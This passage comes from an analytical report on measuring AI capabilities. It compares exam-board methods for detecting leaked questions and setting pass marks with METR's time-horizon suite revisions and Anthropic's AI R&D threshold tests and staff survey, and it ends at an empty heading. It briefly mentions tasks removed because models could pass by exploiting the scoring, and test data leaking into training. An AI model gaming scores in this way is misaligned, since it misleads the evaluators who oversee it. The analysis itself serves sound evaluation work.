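To find the leaked question, the board re-estimates the difficulty of all ten anchors, puts them on the old scale with the faulty link, and compares each with its recorded difficulty. Nine look 0.08 harder, and the leaked one looks 0.72 easier. If the board flags any shift above 0.3, for example, it removes the leaked question from the anchors and recalculates the link from the other nine, whose difficulties then match their recorded values. With 900 answers to each question, the random error in the difference between two difficulty estimates is only about 0.1, so chance is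 very unlikely to explain a shift of 0.8.

Flagging a question doesn't explain why it drifted. Nursing schools may have started to teach the topic better, in which case candidates know more about it. The question can then stay in the exam with a new difficulty, but it can no longer be used as an anchor. A leak is more likely if the change was sudden or concentrated in one place or preparation course, or if candidates answer unusually fast.

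This procedure works only while most of the anchors are sound. If all ten had leaked and become 0.8 logits easier, none would stand out, and the board would conclude that this year's candidates were 0.8 logits better than last year's.

### The invalidated medical exam scores

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a three-step exam for doctors. On 31 January 2024, the USMLE programme announced that it had invalidated the scores of a group of examinees associated with Nepal (NRMP, 2024). It had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance" and said such patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content. It required the examinees to take new exams to validate their results. The announcement did not include the number of people affected, but the blog Awesome Capital (2024) later put it at 832 and reported that many Nepali examinees had scored much higher than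 average and answered faster.

MDedge noted at the time that the programme did not explain how it had identified the scores. *2024 Nepal USMLE Cheating Scandal Explained*, an article by Med School Insiders, a company that coaches applicants, describes comparing each examinee's results on questions known to have leaked with their results on questions that had not. This is strong evidence because each examinee serves as their own control. An exceptionally good doctor should do well on both sets, but someone who has memorised leaked answers does much worse on the fresh questions. For one examinee who sued, the article puts the chance of such results without prior access at less than one in a hundred million.

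The consequences were serious because foreign graduates must pass the first step and the clinical knowledge part of the second to get the certificate that American training programmes require, according to ECFMG's *Statement on Invalidation of USMLE Examination Scores* (2024). One doctor who already had her certificate told the South China Morning Post that hospitals would now avoid Nepali applicants rather than take the risk. A group of graduates sued the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, for national-origin discrimination and demanded $80 million. MedBound Times' *USMLE Cheating Scandal Involving Nepali Students* reports that US courts rejected the challenge.

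The doctors' complaint about being labelled by nationality has some merit, since a pattern across a country doesn't prove that a particular candidate cheated. But an exam board can decide that a score is unreliable without deciding that anyone cheated. Under its rules for nurses, NCSBN may cancel a result because of unusual answer patterns, with no evidence that the candidate did anything wrong, and may offer a free retest. Similarly, an AI developer doesn't have to establish who put test questions into the training data, or whether they meant to, before it stops relying on the score and tests the model on fresh questions.

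### Setting a pass mark and reviewing it

Exam boards usually set a pass mark with a version of the Angoff method. Each member of an expert panel estimates the chance that a candidate who is only just competent would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. Suppose an exam has four questions, with difficulties of −1.0, −0.5, 0.0 and 0.5, and the panel's average estimates are 73%, 62%, 50% and 38%. The just-competent candidate would get 2.23 questions right on average. Under the Rasch model, someone with an ability of 0.0 would also get 2.23 right, so the pass mark is 0.0 on the ability scale.

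Once the pass mark is on the ability scale, the board can replace all four of those questions and candidates will still need an ability of 0.0 to pass, as long as it links the new questions properly. If the pass mark were instead a cut score of 20 out of 40, the ability needed to pass would change whenever the new questions were harder or easier than the old ones.

People are not very good at guessing how often others will get a question right, so NCSBN treats the panel's result as advice. At its 2022 review it also used the Beuk procedure, in which panellists judged the overall competence of new nurses as a group. The board of directors makes the final decision, and also considers past pass rates, the educational readiness of school leavers who want to become nurses, and a survey of employers and nursing teachers.

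The board reviews the mark every three years, or when the exam plan changes. It raised the mark for registered nurses in several steps, from −0.42 logits before April 1998 to 0.00 in April 2013, and has kept it there since. Under the timetable for the latest review (NCSBN, 2025), a panel of judges was to recommend a mark for registered nurses in July 2025, and another panel was to recommend one in September for practical nurses, who have a narrower role. The board would then decide in December. It kept both marks, and they took effect again on 1 April 2026. NCSBN's report to its 2026 annual meeting says the board first reviewed the panels' results and other supporting information, but gives no more detailed reasons. After the previous review, NCSBN (2022) quoted the board's president calling the existing mark an appropriate measure of safe and effective practice.

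The pass rate among first-time, US-educated candidates for registered nursing fell from 91.2% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025, and the board did not lower the pass mark in response. Pearson, which delivers the exam, attributes the change to normal variation in who takes it and when.

An earlier change in the pass rate is harder to interpret. In April 2023 NCSBN introduced a redesigned exam with more emphasis on clinical judgement and kept the pass mark at 0.00. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?* (2026), the pass rate for the same category of candidates rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023. Candidates may have been better prepared, or the redesigned exam may have been easier to pass. NCSBN reports only passes and fails, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Readers can rely on an unchanged pass mark only if they have reason to trust the link between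 the old exam and the new one.

Biologists could try to set a danger threshold for the invented virology test in the same way, by estimating the chance that a model barely able to help a novice grow a virus would answer each question correctly. This is more principled than taking the experts' average score and subtracting a margin. But nursing panels have seen many new nurses, some of them barely competent, while hardly anyone has watched a novice succeed with a model's help and fail without it. Until there are more laboratory trials, the biologists would have little evidence to base their estimates on.

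### What the professional standards require

Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition makes publishers responsible for watching for changes that undermine a test, and for revising or withdrawing the test when such changes occur. Age alone is no reason to withdraw a test that is still useful. A testing programme that uses the same scale over time should check periodically that the scale is stable.

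The *Standards* call on publishers who revise a test to tell users how its specifications have changed, whether the score scale has been adjusted, and how comparable old and new scores are. If the specifications have changed substantially, the publisher should either report scores on a new scale or warn users clearly that they cannot compare the scores directly. The *Standards* also say that the pass mark of a licensing exam should depend on the skills the job requires and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass.

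These professional standards are for tests of people and are not law, but they rule out most unannounced recalibration. Under them, a developer that switched to a more lenient marking program would have to tell readers, and could not present old and new scores as comparable without evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

NCSBN can detect drift because hundreds of people, who mostly learned nursing independently of one another, answer each question. AI evaluators may have only ten models. With ten answers to a question before a suspected leak and ten after it, the random error in the change in its difficulty is about 0.9 logits, so the fall of 0.8 in the example could not be distinguished from chance. Running each model many times gives a better estimate of that model's success rate but doesn't add test-takers. Many models' answers are also not independent evidence, because developers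 often reuse much of the data and many of the methods from one model to build the next. The shortage of test-takers also makes it hard to link AI tests to each other.

Exposure limits also help less with AI tests. They work for nurses because each candidate sees a small part of the pool and remembers a small part of that. If a whole AI test gets into the training data, a model may learn every question, and so may later models trained on the same data. All the anchors can then become easier together, and the drift check cannot distinguish this from a real gain in ability.

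A leaked nursing exam can let an unsafe nurse pass, but a leaked test of dangerous capabilities usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model does badly even on questions it has seen, the leak is no reason to doubt the low score. The greater risk is that a developer dismisses a high score as the result of a leak when the model does have the ability. The USMLE's remedy, a second exam with unseen questions, could show whether it does. A model can take that exam the same day if someone has kept enough good questions in reserve.

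## METR's time horizon: a revised task suite that then ran out of hard tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, because it has too few models to estimate difficulty from their results, as exam boards do from candidates' answers. A task that takes skilled programmers two hours has a difficulty of two hours, even if no model has attempted it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and others at METR, used these times to introduce the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

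### From human hours to a model's score

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The people timed don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours.

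Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the steepness varies by model instead of by item.

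If a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which is close to the value for some recent models, the curve gives it a 70% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is only 12 minutes.

METR measures each task's difficulty in minutes, so it can add and remove tasks freely if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for models, but often they are not. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, had very uneven results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length are in the suite.

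### The January 2026 revision

The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that the removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that models could pass by exploiting the scoring. METR gave 26 of the 53 updated tasks a new human time. It left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

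METR mainly needed longer tasks, because the best models were nearing the limit of what the old suite could measure. The revised suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, down from six in the old suite, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

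At the same time METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running models on tasks, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Both changes affected the new estimates:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
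| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

As with the SAT's new scale, the models stayed in the same order but the distances between them changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 16 to 59 times that of the 1106 version of GPT-4. If a safety policy had required stronger safeguards at a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in December and above it in February, although the model had not changed.

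METR points out that the new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The intervals account for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, the old and new estimates should have been much closer than the intervals require. GPT-4 1106's new estimate still fell outside its old interval, which ended at 4.0 minutes.

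### Why progress looked faster

Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about seven months, but METR carried over its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, took the revision to mean that estimates of AI progress had "gotten a lot faster", and gave the old figure as seven months. Comparing that figure with the new 131 days means comparing different periods as well as different task suites.

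METR explains that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and thinks this justifies a slight change in what the suite measures.

The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the fall for GPT-4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. GPT-4's old and new horizons are both in that 2-to-30-minute range, where a small difference in performance can halve the horizon.

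### Separating the tasks from the software

Changing the tasks and the framework together could have left METR unable to tell which of them had moved the scores. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks under both frameworks, and three of them on the new tasks under both. For OpenAI's o3, that gives all four combinations:

| o3's horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
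| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

On Vivaria, the new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes, and the switch to Inspect then added 3. If the switch is counted first, it lowered the horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then added 41. The size of each effect depends on the order, as it often does with noisy results, but the new tasks raised the horizon either way.

METR also compared success rates task by task. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR concludes that the framework accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for the recent models but less certain for the weak ones, since changing only the framework cut GPT-4o's horizon from about 9 minutes to 6, as did changing only the tasks.

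This test takes little work compared with building the suite, and evaluators could do the same when they change a marking program or a set of prompts. Without it, readers would have had to accept METR's explanation for a 55% rise without being able to check it.

### Linking the versions with few models

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer available to the public, and some had been so far behind the best models when they came out that they would hardly have affected the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Before OpenAI withdrew o1-preview and an early GPT-4, METR ran both on the new tasks under the old framework.

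The advice to run last year's model on both versions of a test works only while that model is still available. Because developers can switch off old models, an outside evaluator has to test them on new tasks before it finishes the new suite, or persuade developers to preserve access.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used seven models with estimates on both versions of the suite to work out how to convert old horizons into new ones. He fitted a line to the logarithms of the new horizons plotted against those of the old ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a single multiplier converts every old horizon into a new one. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

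The new version spreads models further apart. If one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new one, and a tenfold gap becomes sixteenfold. A slope of 1.206 would also shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. That accounts for most of the drop to METR's 131, so much of the apparent acceleration is what we would expect from stretching the scale.

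Seven models are few for this purpose. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models in common, if they were as noisy and as widely spread as these seven. That is more than twice as many as METR re-estimated. The link matters beyond METR because forecasters rely heavily on this one programme. In Costa's sample of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from Time Horizon 1.1.

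METR numbered the new version, published old and new estimates side by side, and released the data. Readers can therefore see that old horizons need converting, though they can convert them only roughly. The released data also let Costa test the link between the two versions without METR's help.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, a common statistical precaution called regularisation, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve drops to 50% only beyond most of the data. A curve that is too shallow reaches that point at a longer task length, which made strong models' horizons too long. Weak models' horizons were too short.

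The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Between February and March, the charted estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The update log on METR's web page has a single line about the correction, which does not give the size of the error. But METR also published a long analysis by one of its researchers, with the faulty formula, the corrected one and the effect on every model.

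The same analysis tried other defensible choices on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite:

| How METR's researcher estimated Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

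The second row's result is perverse, because counting more successes for the model shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. The standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. If the crossing were in the middle of the suite, shorter and longer tasks would both constrain it. Near the end, there are few longer tasks to constrain it, since no task is longer than 30 hours.

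Leaving out public tasks is one way to check for leaked answers. Most of the drop came from removing a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR's researcher thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

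The adjustment for human times allows for a problem similar to item drift in exams, except that the tasks' difficulty was uncertain from the start. About 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the apparent length of the longest tasks is probably due to overestimation, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's researcher thinks the adjustment would probably shorten those horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

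Other corrections go in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if several people gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation it tried. So the rate of progress seems fairly robust to errors in the human times, though less so to a change of tasks. The number of hours for any one strong model is not robust to either, so a threshold set in hours would depend on the less reliable figure.

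### Running out of hard tasks

When METR released the larger suite in January, it warned that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls the suite "nearly saturated".

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

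METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same month. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its web page on 8 May with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

METR reported "at least" 16 hours because its estimate was above that point, beyond which it doesn't trust its estimates. The 95% confidence interval reaches down to 8.5 hours, so "at least" does not mean, as a reader might think, that METR had shown with 95% confidence that the horizon was over 16 hours. Reporting "at least" 16 hours was more honest than printing a precise number, but a lower bound doesn't help rule out a dangerous capability.

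Some critics thought the suite had stopped working long before then. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously better. The overlap is weaker evidence than the post suggests, because each interval includes uncertainty about which tasks were sampled, even though both models attempted the same tasks. Comparing the models task by task, as METR did with its two frameworks, can reveal a difference that the separate intervals hide. The post's request for tasks of 16 hours to five days is better supported, because no statistical method can replace tasks that the best models fail.

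In June, METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5 because of the same shortage. The model solved some of the 38 hard tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR wrote that it would have to develop more ready-to-use hard tasks before it could set a bound by testing alone.

METR could have kept using the suite for a while by switching to the 80% horizon, which was a little over an hour for Opus 4.6 and well within the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the shape of the curve, and some reasonable alternative curves double it. It would also be a poor basis for rule-out arguments, because an attacker who can try many times does not need 80% reliability.

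### What METR relies on now

Since the summer, METR has based its judgements of new Anthropic models on several kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the company's team that tracks AI research capabilities. It also drew on background about earlier models and ran a few tests of its own.

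One of these tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, Sunlight, the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. A third, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning on arguments that people have rated. A speed contest remains useful after pass-or-fail tasks saturate, because a better model can still produce a faster result.

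METR changed the question it asked as well as the evidence it used. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on the model's speedrun result and what Anthropic had reported.

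In the terms of the opening section, METR replaced the time horizon as its main evidence about the newest models. The new evidence bears more directly on the danger that thresholds for automated research describe, because a model can finish 20-hour programming tasks and still choose bad research questions. But it is harder to check, since outsiders can recalculate a horizon from METR's published data but can't repeat an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summaries of these three evaluations before METR approved the final text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

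METR is still pursuing a public scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives an update on public models that METR had tested. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Two of the new tests call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

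With these results, METR can again measure models somewhat more capable than current ones, at least on tasks where success is hard to check. But the staff raters' standards may shift from year to year. METR could guard against this by mixing a few old designs into each new batch without telling the raters which are which, much as exam boards reuse anchor questions.

The November update also uses a new measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), whose modelling method has its own appendix. The index gives METR a second way to follow progress across models, but researchers still have to learn how to interpret it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a puzzle that three METR researchers took up in December. Since early 2026, OpenAI's base models have improved between four and ten times faster than before at predicting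 a fixed sample of the company's code, but neither the MCI nor a similar index from the research group Epoch AI shows a matching jump.

The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering. Both indexes let models use output flexibly, so gains in that skill can raise scores even when a base model's predictions hardly improve. If the balance between this skill and prediction has varied across OpenAI's models over time, one measure can jump while the other continues smoothly. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a smooth line on the MCI is not good evidence that nothing unusual has happened to the underlying models.

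### Timing people who no longer work without AI

METR should keep the human completion times from the old suite. They represent the difficulty of the work, which better tools do not change, so they do not become outdated the way IQ norms do.

Timing people who use AI agents would distort the scale when METR adds new tasks. Suppose a new task takes a person 40 hours alone and 20 hours with an agent. If METR records it as a 20-hour task, a model that succeeds on it 50% of the time would be credited with a horizon of 20 hours instead of 40. An hour at the top of the scale would then represent more work than an hour at the bottom, and AI progress would appear to slow as people's tools improved.

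METR can avoid this by paying people to work without AI, but this gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take three working weeks, and a failed attempt contributes nothing to the average. Estimating how long tasks take is cheaper, and METR did this for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in January, but the estimates have the large errors described above. ErnestScribbler also suspects that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time. He could not test this without more data from METR.

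METR has already had difficulty getting people to work without AI. Its randomised trial of programmers' productivity compares how long developers take to do their own work with and without AI. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. Newer data suggested that recent models speed developers up, but METR's progress report says the method has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to help them, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

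A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 37.5% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 21%. METR likewise thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data indicate.

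Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes task times less reliable as a measure of productivity. If someone works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in three hours, a study that times each task separately will record three hours for each and miss the gain.

METR is changing the study's design and looking for other ways to measure the effect. One is to use software to analyse transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents and estimate how much time the agents saved. Developers don't have to give up AI for this, but the software has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, something the trial used to measure. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR advises scepticism about the size of that figure.

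## Anthropic's AI research tests: retired in favour of staff judgement and internal measures

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability stopped being useful at about the same time as METR's task suite. Until February 2026, the company's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For a model that crossed it, the policy required protection against theft and a written case that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic ran the tests to show that new models were still below the threshold, but the tests could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4.6.

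### The tasks and the scores

The Opus 4.6 system card describes two suites of tasks. In the first, the model writes or improves code, mostly for machine learning. Anthropic set a threshold for each task, usually based on an expert's solution, and estimated how long an expert would need to reach it.

| Task | Mark | Opus 4.6 | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code (kernels) | 100× | 190×, or 427× with experimental software | 8 hours for 200×, 40 hours for 300× |
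| Forecast a time series, medium version | error of 5.8 | 5.76 | 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 | 5.86 (missed) | not given |
| Write software that improves a weaker model's results | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 4–8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions | 4 hours |
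| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% (missed) | 40 hours |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result. This is cautious when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. On the medium forecasting task, Opus 4.6 beat the mark in only one of its attempts. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The best kernel result came from an experimental scaffold and was more than double the best result with the standard one, which suggested to Anthropic that its tools were limiting the model.

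The second suite contains small research projects, some of them scaled down from work that Anthropic's researchers had done. Anthropic set the cutoff at 0.6, low enough that it could be confident any model scoring below it was short of the threshold. A higher score meant that the model needed closer scrutiny, not that it could do a researcher's job. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so Anthropic lost its simplest argument that the models couldn't do that job.

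Anthropic also looked at how staff used Opus 4.6 in their work and found that it failed many tasks an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. So a model could match 40 hours of expert work on one task with a clear score and still fail at ordinary tasks. That is a good reason to stop using these scores to judge whether a model can replace a researcher.

Saturation is a weaker reason to stop running the tests than to stop basing decisions on them. Anthropic announced that it was discontinuing the first suite, which it described as saturated or nearly so, although Opus 4.6 had missed the thresholds for the compiler task and the hard forecasting task. Those two tasks could still have shown differences between Opus 4.6 and its successors. Anthropic could have stopped using the suite for decisions and still published the scores, which would have given readers one continuous series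 while its other measures changed.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

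Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card gives the result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic had reason to follow up with the five, because several had contradicted themselves. Some, for example, also thought the model unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied high risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question as asking about a harder threshold, their answers stayed in the count. Correcting only the errors that overstate risk tends to produce a reassuring result, even if everyone involved is honest.

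METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail because Anthropic used it again in its February risk report. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

METR's most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people give any percentage.

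The survey's wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. They read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, based on its own trials of programmers' productivity.

The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered "unlikely" from the start, up to 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for the 40 failed break-ins in the opening section. Five of the 16 originally disagreed, which gives a 95% range of 11% to 59% for the share of technical staff who disagreed.

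METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, had responded similarly when the model was released. He accepted the decision to release it but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that "the system for that has broken down".

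Anthropic called this rule-out more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also wrote the report on sabotage risks that the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, which made the survey matter less.

### How the threshold changed

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. Later that month, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

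| Policy version | What crosses the threshold | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating progress | – |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Clarified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating research in key domains, with no separate level for an entry-level researcher | Loosened for AI research, widened to other fields |
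| Updated by August 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically accelerating progress through automation | Mostly clarified |

Anthropic announced all three changes. The policy's log records the 2025 split, which gave each level its own safeguards. The published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold for automated AI research.

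The February change, which dropped the entry-level threshold, was the most important. A company can replace its newest researchers with AI long before it can replace a whole research team, so that threshold would have given an earlier warning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as its basic design principle.

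The change was public, but readers can't convert between the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic concluded in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". That doesn't settle whether the model could replace a junior scientist or engineer, which a reader who remembers the February forecast would want to know. Anthropic could have applied both the old and new wording to each new model for a year or so.

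The February loosening had less practical effect than it might seem. It removed a warning level whose main extra safeguard was the sabotage report, but Anthropic had already promised to write that report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed AI R&D-4.

The current wording is more specific about replacement. Under the Mythos 5.1 card, the condition is met if models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The alternative condition is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic assesses this by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

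Version 2.2, the policy in force when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, already used the factor of two, defining dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, whether observed or projected. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it, and took the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The new test compares the present pace with what the pace would have been without much help from AI. This measures the danger more directly, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without that help.

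The condition about acceleration also addresses a gap that METR pointed out in the February risk report. The report argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the research directions, progress might become dangerously fast even if no researcher lost their job.

### What replaced the tests

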